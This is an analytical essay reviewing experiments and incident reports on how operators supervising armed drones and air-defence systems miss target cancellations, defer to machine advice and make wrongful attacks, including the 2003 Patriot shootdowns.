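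The two experiments produced different results on delay. Stone and colleagues found that students forgot no more orders after five minutes than after one. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the overlapping orders in the older experiment helped, because each new one reminded students of the others. If so, an operator who receives a single restriction in an otherwise routine mission may be more likely to forget it than one who receives several.

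Wilson and colleagues sometimes interrupted the students between the order and the action by switching them to a different sector for 27 seconds. This made no difference to the error rate, although 70% of the students named the special order as the task that the interruption made hardest. Seeing the aircraft again may have reminded them of the order. In *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment*, interruptions made people forget more of their intentions when they had to rely on memory alone, but not when they could set their own reminders.

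Professionals should forget less often than these students, but they can still forget when nothing on the screen reminds them. In PsyPost's *Study shows how interruptions could screw up the prospective memory*, Wilson says of a similar experiment that expert controllers would forget far less often. McGuire and Gutzwiller tested military officers, who had to state the room number after sorting the last badge and before driving on, with no reminder on the screen. They did so 46% of the time under low stress and 74% under high stress, compared with 93% for the rule about doctors.

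The benefit of stress is uncertain. The researchers had planned for 152 participants, and the effect appeared only among participants who did the memory tasks in the second half of the session. A second task, listening for pairs of odd numbers, did not significantly increase forgetting. This is evidence against the idea that any extra work makes people forget orders, though listening to numbers may be less demanding than controlling more vehicles.

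McGuire and Gutzwiller also cite an experiment by Möschl and colleagues that bears more directly on cancelled targets. Under high demand, stressed participants were more likely to make a special response that they no longer had any reason to make. An operator who bombs a cancelled target makes much the same mistake.

### The right order, the wrong aircraft

An operator may understand and remember a restriction but apply it to the wrong vehicle. In about 3% of trials in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, students pressed an arrow key for an aircraft that the order did not name. Forgetting was far more common, but the message had appeared right beside the correct aircraft. An operator who reads "Target 21 cancelled" in a chat window has to work out which vehicle is heading for Target 21.

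Restrictions are probably harder to remember when an operator supervises more vehicles. At the end of each trial, Stone and colleagues asked their students which planes they had been told to divert, and where. The students gave significantly more wrong answers after trials with seven or eight planes than after trials with fewer, although the number of orders was always three.

### How a queue alone causes errors

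Even an operator who never overlooks, misreads or forgets a message can act too late if other work comes first. Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, describe a computer model by Donmez and colleagues that treats the supervisor of several vehicles as a server that handles queued tasks one at a time. The simplest version of this idea is a standard result from queueing theory that needs only one formula.

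Suppose tasks arrive at an average rate of *a* per second and the operator can handle *m* per second. The operator is then busy for a share *a/m* of the time. If tasks arrive at random, handling times vary at random, and the operator takes tasks in order of arrival, then

P(not finished within *t* seconds) = exp(−(*m* − *a*)*t*)

If a task takes 10 seconds on average, *m* is 0.1. An operator who is busy half the time receives 0.05 tasks per second, and one who is busy 80% of the time receives 0.08. If a restriction arrives 30 seconds before release, the chance of missing the deadline is exp(−0.05 × 30), or 22%, for the first operator and exp(−0.02 × 30), or 55%, for the second. So 60% more tasks make an operator about two and a half times as likely to be too late.

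The operator can reduce this risk by dealing with restrictions first. How much depends on whether the operator finishes the current task or drops it immediately:

| Share of time busy | Restriction waits its turn | Operator finishes current task first | Operator drops current task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22% | 12% | 5% |
| 70% | 41% | 15% | 5% |
| 80% | 55% | 17% | 5% |

The last 5% remains because operators sometimes need more than 30 seconds to handle the restriction itself. The middle row shows the workload ceiling of 0.7 that Mitchell and colleagues cite. An operator at that ceiling who took messages in order would handle two in five restrictions too late.

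Real operators depart from this model in several ways, some of which make the risk higher and others lower:

- **Handling times.** The model lets them vary widely. If every task took exactly 10 seconds, the chance of being late would fall from 22% to 5% for the operator who is busy half the time, and from 55% to 37% for the one who is busy 80% of the time.
- **Arrivals.** The model spreads them at random, but one event in a battle often sets off others. Clusters like those in the busy MIT sessions would lengthen the queue.
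- **Working speed.** The model keeps it constant. Donmez and colleagues let it change with workload. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* notes that people usually finish an interrupted task more slowly and with more errors, so an operator who drops everything for a restriction pays for it afterwards.
- **Shortcuts.** Operators can also save time by lowering their standards. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain in which participants redirected missiles in flight under a time limit. They often chose a missile that was good enough instead of the best one. An operator might clear the queue in the same way by skimming messages, and then misread one.
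- **Noticing.** The model treats the operator as aware of every task the moment it arrives. At MIT, most of the time that aircraft spent waiting passed before the operator had noticed that they needed attention. If an operator takes 8 seconds to notice a restriction, only 22 are left. The chance of being late then rises from 22% to 33% at half load and from 55% to 64% at 80% load. Even for an operator who drops everything after noticing, it rises from 5% to 11%.

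The percentages show that operators are late much more often as spare time runs out, and that even a competent, attentive operator can be too late. They are not forecasts for any real weapon system.

### Which errors would more time cure?

More time reliably reduces queueing errors. In the simple model, an operator who takes tasks in order needs 60 seconds to bring the risk down to 5% when busy half the time, and 150 seconds when busy 80% of the time. More time also helps an operator who is slow to notice a message, if the message stays visible, but not one who missed a half-second tone, unless the tone sounds again.

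An operator who misreads an order as permitting an attack has no reason to read it again, and one who unknowingly withdraws the wrong aircraft has no reason to check the choice. Extra time would help only if something on the display, or another person, revealed the mistake.

Earlier notice can make an operator who is relying on memory more likely to forget a restriction. The students in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues forgot more orders when they had nearly two minutes' notice than when they had 37 seconds. An earlier warning clearly helps if the operator can delete the target as soon as the message arrives, but it also leaves more time to forget if the operator has to wait for the aircraft to reach the target and then refrain from firing.

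## Do errors become more likely as a mission goes on?

As a mission goes on, the operator has been working for longer, tasks may arrive faster, and each new restriction may leave less spare time before weapon release.

Suppose an operator is in the eighth hour of a shift. Refuelling delays have pushed three strikes into the same five minutes, and a cancellation arrives 40 seconds before one of them. If the operator misses the cancellation, the cause could be fatigue, the rush of tasks or the short notice. A fresh operator would have done better only if the cause was fatigue. In the simple queue model, extra work or short notice was enough to make an operator late, even without fatigue.

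### How an experiment could tell them apart

An experimenter would have to vary the three factors separately. In a two-hour simulated mission, headquarters could cancel some targets in the first half hour and others in the last. In both periods, some cancellations would come during a busy spell and others during a quiet one, and some would leave the operator 30 seconds to respond and others three minutes. Each participant would face all eight combinations.

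Every cancellation would then count in all three comparisons. Confirming a difference as large as the one between the two tempos at MIT takes about 82 cancellations on each side of a comparison. Twenty-one participants with eight cancellations each would provide 168, or 84 on each side, whether they are divided into early and late, busy and quiet spells, or long and short notice. These numbers assume that errors are independent. An experimenter would need many more cancellations to learn whether the causes interact, and they may well do so, since McGuire and Gutzwiller found that stress affected memory only late in the session.

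The participants would need thorough training first, because beginners make fewer mistakes as they practice, which can hide the effect of fatigue. They also shouldn't know when the session will end, since people often try harder when they know they are almost done.

### Two hours at a steady pace

*Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) reports an experiment that comes close to isolating the effect of time on task. 131 psychology students each supervised four simulated drones for two hours, with about two tasks a minute throughout. The hardest task was deciding whether to authorize a strike. The student saw a picture of tanks, with slight differences in dimensions and gun length between friendly and enemy ones. Software marked the tanks it identified as enemies and recommended whether to strike, and the student had 20 seconds to confirm or overrule the recommendation. The software was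 right 60% of the time for about half the students and 86.7% of the time for the rest.

The table shows how much accuracy on strike decisions changed from the first 15 minutes, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small change, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Minutes into the mission | Less reliable advice | More reliable advice |
|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.29 | −0.79 |
| 30–45 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
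| 45–60 | −0.62 | −0.09 |
| 60–75 | −0.53 | −0.47 |
| 75–90 | −1.04 | −1.02 |
| 90–105 | −1.99 | −0.37 |
| 105–120 | +0.17 | +0.12 |

Students with the less reliable advice performed fairly steadily for 45 minutes, did worse for the next hour, and recovered completely in the last 15 minutes. Comparing only the first and last 15 minutes would therefore have shown no decline. The students could see on the map that the vehicles were nearing the end of their routes, and Wohleber suspects that this prompted them to try harder.

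Fatigue may not explain the whole dip. Between minutes 75 and 90, accuracy fell by almost the same amount in both groups, although they received different advice. If everyone saw the pictures in the same order, a few hard ones could have caused the drop, because each quarter-hour contained only seven to nine strike decisions. The students also had an easier task, counting diamonds on a map. Both groups did worse at it in the second and fourth quarter-hours but better in the third, which looks more like uneven difficulty than tiredness.

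The students followed the software's advice on strike decisions less as time went on. Wohleber had expected the opposite, on the theory that tired people save effort by leaving decisions to the machine. This is some evidence that automation bias does not necessarily grow with fatigue.

The accuracy figures combine approved strikes on friendly tanks with refused strikes on enemy tanks, so it is unclear whether wrongful attacks became more common. The rule against hitting friendly tanks stayed the same throughout, so operators never had to notice a new order.

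### Is a quiet mission worse than a busy one?

Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, varied time and load separately. They put 22 US soldiers, who were not specifically drone operators, in an Army drone simulator. The soldiers watched a map on a tablet and pressed one key when a symbol changed and another when an enemy symbol appeared. They worked for two hours at four events a minute and two hours at 19, in balanced order, with a 15-minute break between.

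At the slow rate, accuracy fell from about 92% in the first 15 minutes to 88% in the next 15 and roughly 80% after that. At the fast rate, it averaged about 91% and did not fall significantly. This suggests that too little work did more harm than a lot of it, but the combined effect of load and time was not significant, so accuracy may not have changed differently at the two rates. In a second session, however, the soldiers' accuracy at the fast rate was lower between minutes 30 and 105 than in the first 15 minutes.

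An operator can make more errors at a lower error rate if events come more often. An operator who is 80% accurate at four events a minute makes about 12 mistakes in 15 minutes, while one who is 91% accurate at 19 events a minute makes about 26. If restrictions come up more often when a mission gets busy, the operator may miss more of them even while catching a larger share.

The soldiers' task needed only a quick keypress, and heavier load seems to harm performance more when each task requires some thought. Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2019) studied overload in a demanding version of the simulator that the psychology students used, in *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation*. According to Wohleber's summary, overload tended to make participants less accurate, and they left more of the surveillance tasks undone.

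### Four quiet hours

Real drone missions last much longer than two hours. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) gives average shifts of 12 hours for US Air Force drone pilots and 8 hours for Army drone pilots. Cummings, one of the researchers behind the 2005 experiment, supervised this MIT master's thesis. Hart tested 39 people in a four-hour mission and got usable data from 30 because of software failures. Those 30 were 19 to 32 years old, and 43% had military experience.

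Each participant supervised a boat and three aircraft, one of them armed, as they searched for, tracked and destroyed targets. Only four targets appeared, one an hour. The required work took up less than 2% of the participants' time, but they gave themselves extra tasks and were busy 11% of the time. They sat in groups of three and could eat, talk, read or use the internet.

Hart used video to classify what the operators were doing. They gave the screen their full attention 34% of the time, watched it while doing something else 22% of the time, and ignored it the other 44%. Full attention fell by 13 percentage points from the first hour to the second and by another 7 in the third, then stayed about level. Given the overall average, these changes imply roughly 46%, 34%, 27% and 29% in the four hours. New targets appeared at a steady rate, so an increase in tasks probably doesn't explain the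 decline.

Less attention did not always mean worse results. The person with the second-best score spent much of the session in a two-hour political argument, but checked the mission about 42 times an hour. This worked well in a slow mission, but the checks were an average of 86 seconds apart, so an operator checking at that rate could miss a 30-second veto window entirely unless an alarm sounded.

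Hart compares the quiet mission with an earlier experiment on a faster version of the same simulator, which *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* describes, and concludes that low workload did not necessarily lower performance. Participants in the quiet mission got both the best and the worst scores. More than a third destroyed every hostile target, which nobody in the faster version managed, but five destroyed none. The two missions were hardly equivalent, though, because the quiet one had two hostile targets in four hours and the faster one had five in ten minutes.

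Hart did not count wrong attacks. Participants labelled each target hostile, unknown or friendly and had to approve every weapon launch, but the scores measured only how many targets they found and destroyed, and how quickly, with no penalty for attacking a target they had mislabelled as hostile. Hart reports these scores only for the whole session, so they can't show whether performance fell along with attention.

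The chat window results are more relevant to missed restrictions. Participants took 19 seconds on average to answer a question, and the slowest averaged 48 seconds. The command centre also sent orders through the chat window to search particular places, and participants put only 73% of these searches in the right place. Those who did best at destroying hostile targets tended to carry out the search orders more slowly and less accurately. Hart thinks they were concentrating on the target and neglected the messages. An operator in that state could easily miss a cancellation, but the correlations were modest, and with so many comparisons a few would be significant by chance. The results are also based on averages over four hours, which do not show whether people responded worse near the end.

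### When later also means busier

In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* (Planke, Lim and colleagues, 2020), five aerospace students searched for wildfires with simulated drones. The mission had three consecutive ten-minute phases. The students started with three drones, and in the later phases they had more than six and a larger area to search.

The students' average workload rating rose from 2.9 in the first phase to 5.9 in the second and 7.8 in the third. Their ratings of their own situation awareness fell from 9.6 to 6.2 and then 4.0. Every student did the phases in the same order, so the experiment can't separate the effect of extra drones from the effect of time. The extra drones are the more likely cause, because half an hour is a short time to become exhausted. Planke and colleagues could have tested this by giving some students the hardest phase first,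 or by leaving others with three drones throughout.

The students rated all three phases from memory after the mission ended. A count of neglected upkeep jobs, such as low fuel or poor communications, also rose from phase to phase. This rise was almost unavoidable because each extra drone could add as many as six points.

Planke and colleagues noticed that students sometimes failed to take over a drone that needed help. Some were busy with another task, some overlooked the drone, and others assumed the automation would solve the problem. The drones were unarmed and nobody had to obey a late ban on an attack, but the same failures could let a barred attack go ahead.

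### Tired crews and tired shooters

The evidence about real drone crews mostly concerns how they feel. Hart cites a 2006 study of crews flying the Predator, an armed US drone, in which 92% of pilots reported moderate to total boredom. Even four-hour shifts left crews tired and bored, and boredom slowed their responses. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2014 investigation of more than 400 US military drone accidents and mishaps that found inattention was one of the main contributors. But such accidents usually involve a damaged or lost aircraft. Neither study, as cited, counts attacks that broke an order or relates them to the hour of the shift.

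Experiments with rifles measure wrongful shots more directly. In *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, soldiers had to shoot at most of the targets that appeared and hold fire on a few. Across sessions with and without a tiring mental task beforehand, they fired on about 40% of the occasions when they should have held fire, and the rate was high in both. The paper attributes these errors to a failure to suppress a highly repetitive response, and concludes that mental fatigue made the soldiers' decisions worse. Fatigue did not significantly affect how accurately they shot. If the same is true of drone operators, a supervisor who checks only whether weapons hit their targets will not notice that the operator's judgement is getting worse.

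Most targets in the MIT sessions were also permitted. But a soldier who fires every few seconds builds a much stronger habit than an operator who attacks a target every minute or two, so the 40% figure can't be used to estimate the error rate of drone operators.

Lost sleep has less consistent effects. *Caffeine improves reaction time, vigilance and logical reasoning* cites one experiment in which sleep loss reduced the shooting accuracy of conventional troops, and another in which special forces shot as well as before. In the paper's own experiment, people short of sleep made friend-or-foe decisions equally well with caffeine and with a placebo. The experiment did not compare them with rested people, so it does not show whether sleep loss impaired those decisions.

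### How far the claim has been shown

None of these experiments measured whether operators miss more restrictions late in a mission, so the claim that they do is an inference. It is strongest for a late rush of tasks, where the evidence is the 2005 experiment's weak result on tempo and the queues that formed late in some sessions. For shrinking slack, the argument rests on the arithmetic of queues and deadlines, which is the same at any point in a mission.

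Time on task has the most experimental evidence, which does not show a steady rise in errors. The soldiers' accuracy at the slow rate dropped within half an hour and then levelled off, attention in the four-hour mission stopped falling after the third hour, and the students deciding on strikes recovered at the end. If missed restrictions follow the same pattern, an operator is about as likely to miss a cancellation an hour into a quiet mission as in the fourth hour. None of these missions lasted longer than four hours, so performance could still decline again towards the end of a twelve-hour shift.

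## Is it safer if the machine must ask, or if the operator must object?

A tired or busy operator will sometimes miss a deadline. The vehicle then holds its fire under management by consent but attacks under management by exception. Consent therefore protects against slow operators, but much less against those who never noticed the restriction, because they are likely to approve the attack.

### One hundred barred attacks

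Suppose that restrictions bar 100 planned attacks. The operator fails to notice 10% of the restrictions, and in 20% of all cases fails to respond before the deadline. When the operator responds in time but has not noticed the restriction, the attack goes ahead. If the two failures are independent, the 100 cases divide as follows:

| What the operator does | Cases | By exception | By consent |
|---|---|---|---|
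| Notices the restriction, responds in time | 72 | No attack | No attack |
| Notices the restriction, responds too late | 18 | Wrong attack | No attack |
| Does not notice, responds in time | 8 | Wrong attack | Wrong attack |
| Does not notice, does not respond in time | 2 | Wrong attack | No attack |
| **Wrong attacks** | | **28** | **8** |

Requiring consent also delays permitted attacks. One in five does not go ahead on time because the operator responds late, whereas all go ahead on time under management by exception. An aircraft that can circle and try again may lose only a few minutes, but a moving target may escape.

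The trade-off has a simple general form. If *u* is the share of restrictions that the operator does not notice and *s* is the share of late responses, then

Wrong attacks by exception = *u* + *s* − *us*

Wrong attacks by consent = *u* − *us*

The difference is *s*, the share of late responses. It stays the same even if the same busy moments cause both failures, because the failures then overlap by more than the product *us*, which lowers both totals equally.

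Consent therefore prevents a share *s* of the barred attacks and blocks the same share of the permitted ones. If five of every 100 planned attacks are barred and the operator is late 20% of the time, consent prevents one wrong attack and blocks 19 permitted ones. Consent is the better rule if the commander considers a wrong attack more than 19 times as bad as a blocked one. Most commanders would presumably think this of an attack on a hospital, but perhaps not of an attack on an enemy radar that another formation was about to bomb anyway. A slower operator would increase both numbers in the same proportion, so the ratio would not change.

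### What happened when researchers compared them

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared the two rules in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*. Twelve participants supervised one, two or four simulated drones in a search for targets, under manual control, management by consent and management by exception. The software's recommendations were always right for some participants and right 95% of the time for the others. The researchers did not tell participants which version they had.

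Management by consent had clear performance advantages over manual control and management by exception. The effect of the automation level on ratings of workload, situation awareness and trust depended on the other conditions. The researchers measured how efficiently participants completed the mission and how often they caught a wrong recommendation, so the experiment concerns bad advice more than late orders. Its twelve participants are also too few to settle the question.

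The result fits an older argument for giving the machine only part of the job. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes how researchers came to see intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved, so that they understand the situation better and can step in more easily when needed. An operator who must approve each action has to look at it, at least briefly.

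The MIT experiment neither confirms nor contradicts this, because it did not test consent and recorded too few errors to rank the levels it did test. Nobody appears to have compared the two rules by cancelling targets at short notice and counting the wrong attacks under each.

### The case for letting the machine go ahead

The example of the 100 attacks is unfair to management by exception in one respect, because it assumes the operator is equally busy under both rules. The operator must respond to every attack under management by consent, but management by exception requires a response only to the few attacks that should not happen. With fewer boxes to answer, the operator has more time to read messages and look after the other vehicles.

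The queue model from earlier gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose the extra approvals keep the operator busy 80% of the time under consent, compared with 50% under exception, and each response is due within 30 seconds. An operator who takes tasks in order is then late 55% of the time under consent and 22% under exception. If 10% of restrictions still go unnoticed, about 30 of every 100 barred attacks go ahead under exception, compared with four or five under consent. But consent also blocks 55 of every 100 permitted attacks.

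Few commanders would accept a mission in which over half the strikes fail because nobody answered a dialog box. In a defensive battery, where an incoming missile leaves only seconds to respond, a blocked shot can also lead to the deaths of the people the battery protects, although the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show that hasty shots can kill friendly aircrew. Management by exception can improve the mission as a whole if it frees enough of the operator's attention, which should also help the operator notice more restrictions. But to reduce wrong attacks from 28 to 8 in the original example, it would have to cut unnoticed restrictions and late responses to about 4% each.

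Commanders who want to keep consent could instead press the operator to answer faster, but the operator can do this by approving attacks without checking them. An operator who was never late but approved 28 of the 100 barred attacks unread would do as badly as one working under management by exception. How much safer consent is therefore depends on whether operators examine attacks before approving them.

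### People who changed their minds for a robot

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on how easily a machine's advice can lead people to abandon their own judgement. Both were run at the University of California, Merced, the first with 135 undergraduates and the second with 423 adults online. The participants were not weapons operators, and the task did not imitate real military targeting.

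In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight aerial photographs in about five seconds. Each carried a symbol that meant either enemy fighters or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave an opinion, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was theirs. It could not actually interpret the pictures, and it disagreed with the participant half the time, whether or not the participant was right.

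| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision on firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct before the robot gave its opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, participants' answers after a disagreement with the robot were less accurate than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their identifications 67.9% of the time with a talking humanoid and 65.1% of the time with a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box.

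Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and suggest that one might have expected participants to discount a robot that disagreed with them so often. But participants had almost no chance of finding out that the robot was useless. Nobody told them after each round who had been right, and 12 rounds were too few to judge the robot by how often it agreed with them. A person who is right 72% of the time would agree with an equally accurate, independent robot in about seven rounds out of 12, compared with six for the random robot.

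If the robot had been more accurate than the participants, changing their answers would usually have been correct. Participants in the second experiment believed it was, rating its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Their mistake was to assume, without evidence, that the robot was accurate. Real operators might make the same assumption about a new system, although they would normally have trained with it and might know its test results.

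Two findings are more encouraging for barred targets. Participants were less willing to change their minds after first identifying civilians than after first identifying enemies. Those who kept their answers had also been more confident initially (66 out of 100 in the first experiment, compared with 49 for those who changed them). An operator who has read a clear cancellation should be much surer than someone recalling a symbol seen for half a second. The greater danger is an operator who has not read the cancellation, or only half remembers it, and takes the machine's request as a sign that the attack is still on.

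Participants could take as long as they liked over each decision, and Holbrook and colleagues accept that the task was not particularly stressful. The experiments therefore show that people can defer to a bad adviser without time pressure, but not what effect a heavy workload would add.

### Cadets who ignored the labels

An experiment with military trainees produced nearly the opposite result. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested 81 officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024, with Australian Army funding. Each cadet played the gunner of a remotely operated weapon and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger carrying a weapon or a harmless object approached or walked past friendly troops. The rules of engagement allowed the cadets to fire only after positively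 identifying hostile intent.

Some clips had labels like those that image-recognition software puts on a screen, some correct and some wrong, and the rest had none. The first 54 cadets saw clear footage, and the labels did not affect their decisions. For a man in military clothing with a rifle, the modeled chance of a correct decision was 93.7% whether the label was right or wrong. The researchers therefore darkened and blurred the clips for the other 27 cadets to make the labels more useful. Again the labels had no statistically significant effect, but with only 27 cadets, the second round could easily have missed a moderate one.

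In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues offer one explanation. They had warned the cadets that the labels could be wrong, so some cadets may have decided to ignore them. Many also said they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake, which was sensible because its labels were wrong about as often as they were right. The cadets could also see the person, while the participants at Merced had only their memory of a symbol that had disappeared.

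The two studies are therefore compatible. People seem to rely on a machine's advice when they cannot check it and have not seen it fail, and to disregard it when they can see it is wrong. A late cancellation resembles the Merced task because a cancelled depot looks the same as before.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also appear to misread a worrying result about unaided judgement in the Australian experiment. They write that cadets who saw the clear footage were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have fired, and conclude that cadets hesitated to shoot. But in a set of clips evenly divided between threats and harmless people, those rates would give an overall accuracy of 82.5%, rather than the published 77.6%.

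The numbers fit if the percentages describe the cadets' own choices, as the title of the accompanying chart says. On that reading, 96.1% of the decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of the decisions to shoot were right. For 77.6% of their 648 decisions to be right overall, the 54 cadets must have fired about 440 times, including roughly 137 shots at harmless people. They would then have shot at about 41% of the harmless people and held fire on about 3% of the real threats. The same calculation for the blurred footage gives 52% and 8%.

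The researchers' model also supports this reading. In the clear footage, the modelled chance of a correct decision was only 32% when a man in military clothing held a camera. Many cadets probably mistook the unusually shaped camera for a weapon, so the high rate of wrongful shots may be due more to this one object than to how cadets decide in general. Still, most of the cadets who decided wrongly believed they were right. They had to click before the weapon would fire, as an operator does under management by consent, and this did not stop them from breaking the rules of engagement.

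Workload was low here too. The cadets watched one scene at a time with no other vehicles to supervise, and several complained that the clips were too slow.

### Soldiers who knew better and fired anyway

In *To Shoot or Not to Shoot?* (2023), Camacho, Bolton and colleagues tested how people respond to spoken instructions about targets. The pilot study began as a class project at the University of Virginia and was meant to inform plans for US Army fighting vehicles with smaller crews. Its 14 participants were five students, five reserve officer trainees and four active-duty soldiers. Each decided 54 times whether to fire on armed robots or drones, with 20 seconds per decision. The instructions came from a human, a small humanoid robot or a computer voice, and participants knew that any of the three could be wrong.

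Participants identified the enemy correctly at least 98% of the time and made the right decision about firing 93% to 97% of the time, depending on the group and the source of the instruction. The students mostly ignored the instructions, while the soldiers and trainees listened to the whole command before acting. The soldiers did slightly better than the students, which Camacho and colleagues attribute to the soldiers' training. For example, trained participants recognised that they should refuse an instruction to fire a heavy machine gun with friendly troops within 1,000 metres.

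In the most relevant observation, all four soldiers said aloud when they recognised that they should not shoot, yet some of them then fired. Camacho and colleagues do not say how often this happened. The slip looks like the habit intrusion in the air traffic control experiments. Management by consent may encourage it, since an operator who has approved twenty attacks in a row could click "approve" on the next one out of habit.

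Camacho and colleagues describe their participants as overloaded with tasks, but the participants rated their workload as moderate. The workload results are also unreliable, because Camacho and colleagues report in one passage that the robot's instructions produced the lowest workload and in another that they produced the highest. Participants made one decision at a time, so the study does not show how people behave when several vehicles need attention at once.

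### Would operators learn when to refuse?

Experience might teach operators which recommendations to check more closely, but only if they can tell which ones went wrong. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people play a naval game with two AI advisers. One recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and the other how many to use for attack. Players had 30 seconds for each decision while the game continued, and saw the final result only at the end.

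Players changed their strategy more after a bad result than after a good one, but they often blamed the wrong adviser. Choosing numbers of aircraft is very different from approving a strike. However, a drone operator may also not learn for hours, if ever, that a target was barred, and may have approved recommendations from several systems in the meantime.

### How much does the operator add?

An operator who approves everything the machine proposes might as well not be there. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure how far an operator is from that point. Their model uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. The operator's share of responsibility is the part of the uncertainty about the final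 decision that remains once the machine's verdict is known:

Share = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

Y is the machine's verdict, X is the operator's decision, and H is entropy. H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two taken together.

Suppose the machine examines 100 objects and classifies 50 as targets and 50 as harmless. The operator overrules it five times in each group, so the final decision is still to attack 50 objects and spare 50. H(X) and H(Y) are both one bit. The four combinations of verdict and decision occur 45, 5, 5 and 45 times, which gives H(X,Y) = 1.47 bits. The operator's share is (1.47 − 1) / 1, or 47%. The share falls to 14% if the operator overrules the machine only once in each group, and to zero if the operator never overrules it.

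Douer and Meyer then calculate what a perfectly rational operator would do. The better the machine is at telling targets from other objects, the more sense it makes to follow it. In their example, the operator's share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good at this as the operator. They conclude that a policy of keeping a human in the loop can leave a person legally responsible for outcomes they barely influence.

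The measure shows how much the operator influences decisions but not whether that influence improves them, since an operator who ignored the machine and decided by coin toss would have a share of 100%.

Cancelled targets also show that a smaller human share can mean fewer wrong attacks. Suppose the machine proposes 100 attacks, five of them on cancelled targets, because it cannot read cancellations. The operator refuses four of those five and approves the other 96 attacks, including one on a cancelled target. The machine's verdict never varies, so H(Y) is zero and the operator's share is 100%, despite all those approvals. If the machine could read cancellations and withdrew all five attacks itself, an operator who always agreed would have a share of zero, and no cancelled target would be destroyed.

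In the model, the operator's share can be the same under consent, where the machine must ask, and exception, where the operator must object. The operator makes the same decision on the same information, and the only difference is which decision needs a click. An operator who always responded in time would wrongly cause ten of the 100 barred attacks under either rule. Douer and Meyer point out that this comparison leaves out time.

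## What do real mistaken attacks show?

Most participants in the experiments above were students, and none had a live weapon. Real operators have attacked aircraft and buildings they were supposed to spare, and official investigators have reconstructed several of these attacks in detail. Most of the reconstructed attacks began with a wrong identification rather than a missed order.

### A Tornado that looked like a missile

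The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground. Its computer classifies whatever the radar detects. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on such systems, describes Patriot's two firing modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Semi-automatic mode is a form of management by consent, and automatic mode is a form of management by exception.

Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

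The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. It sorted objects partly by how they flew, and its criteria were broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The descending Tornado met those criteria, so the crew saw a symbol for a missile coming directly at them.

The battery's crew could also check with an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't reply. The board concluded that the jet's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not show. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

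The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and the British board found that they had complied with the rules for anti-radiation missiles. US Central Command reached the same conclusion, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). But the British board also found that the rules were not robust enough to stop a crew from mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile and shooting it down in self-defence.

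More time would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on recognizing generic threats and paid little attention to false alarms or to the weapons Iraq actually had.

The board also listed "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, by which it meant that the battery was largely on its own. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly.

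The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, but does not state the firing mode. Hawley's account suggests it was automatic, because he describes commanders looking afterwards for a way to stay in that mode. It is therefore unclear whether the crew approved a mistaken attack or failed to stop one.

### An order that fired a missile

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look at any target before the system fired. Hawley explains that they ordered the batteries to put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

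On 2 April 2003, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters wanted the batteries to prepare to fire, so he ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired at once. Hawley says the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot, in the rush, what his order would do.

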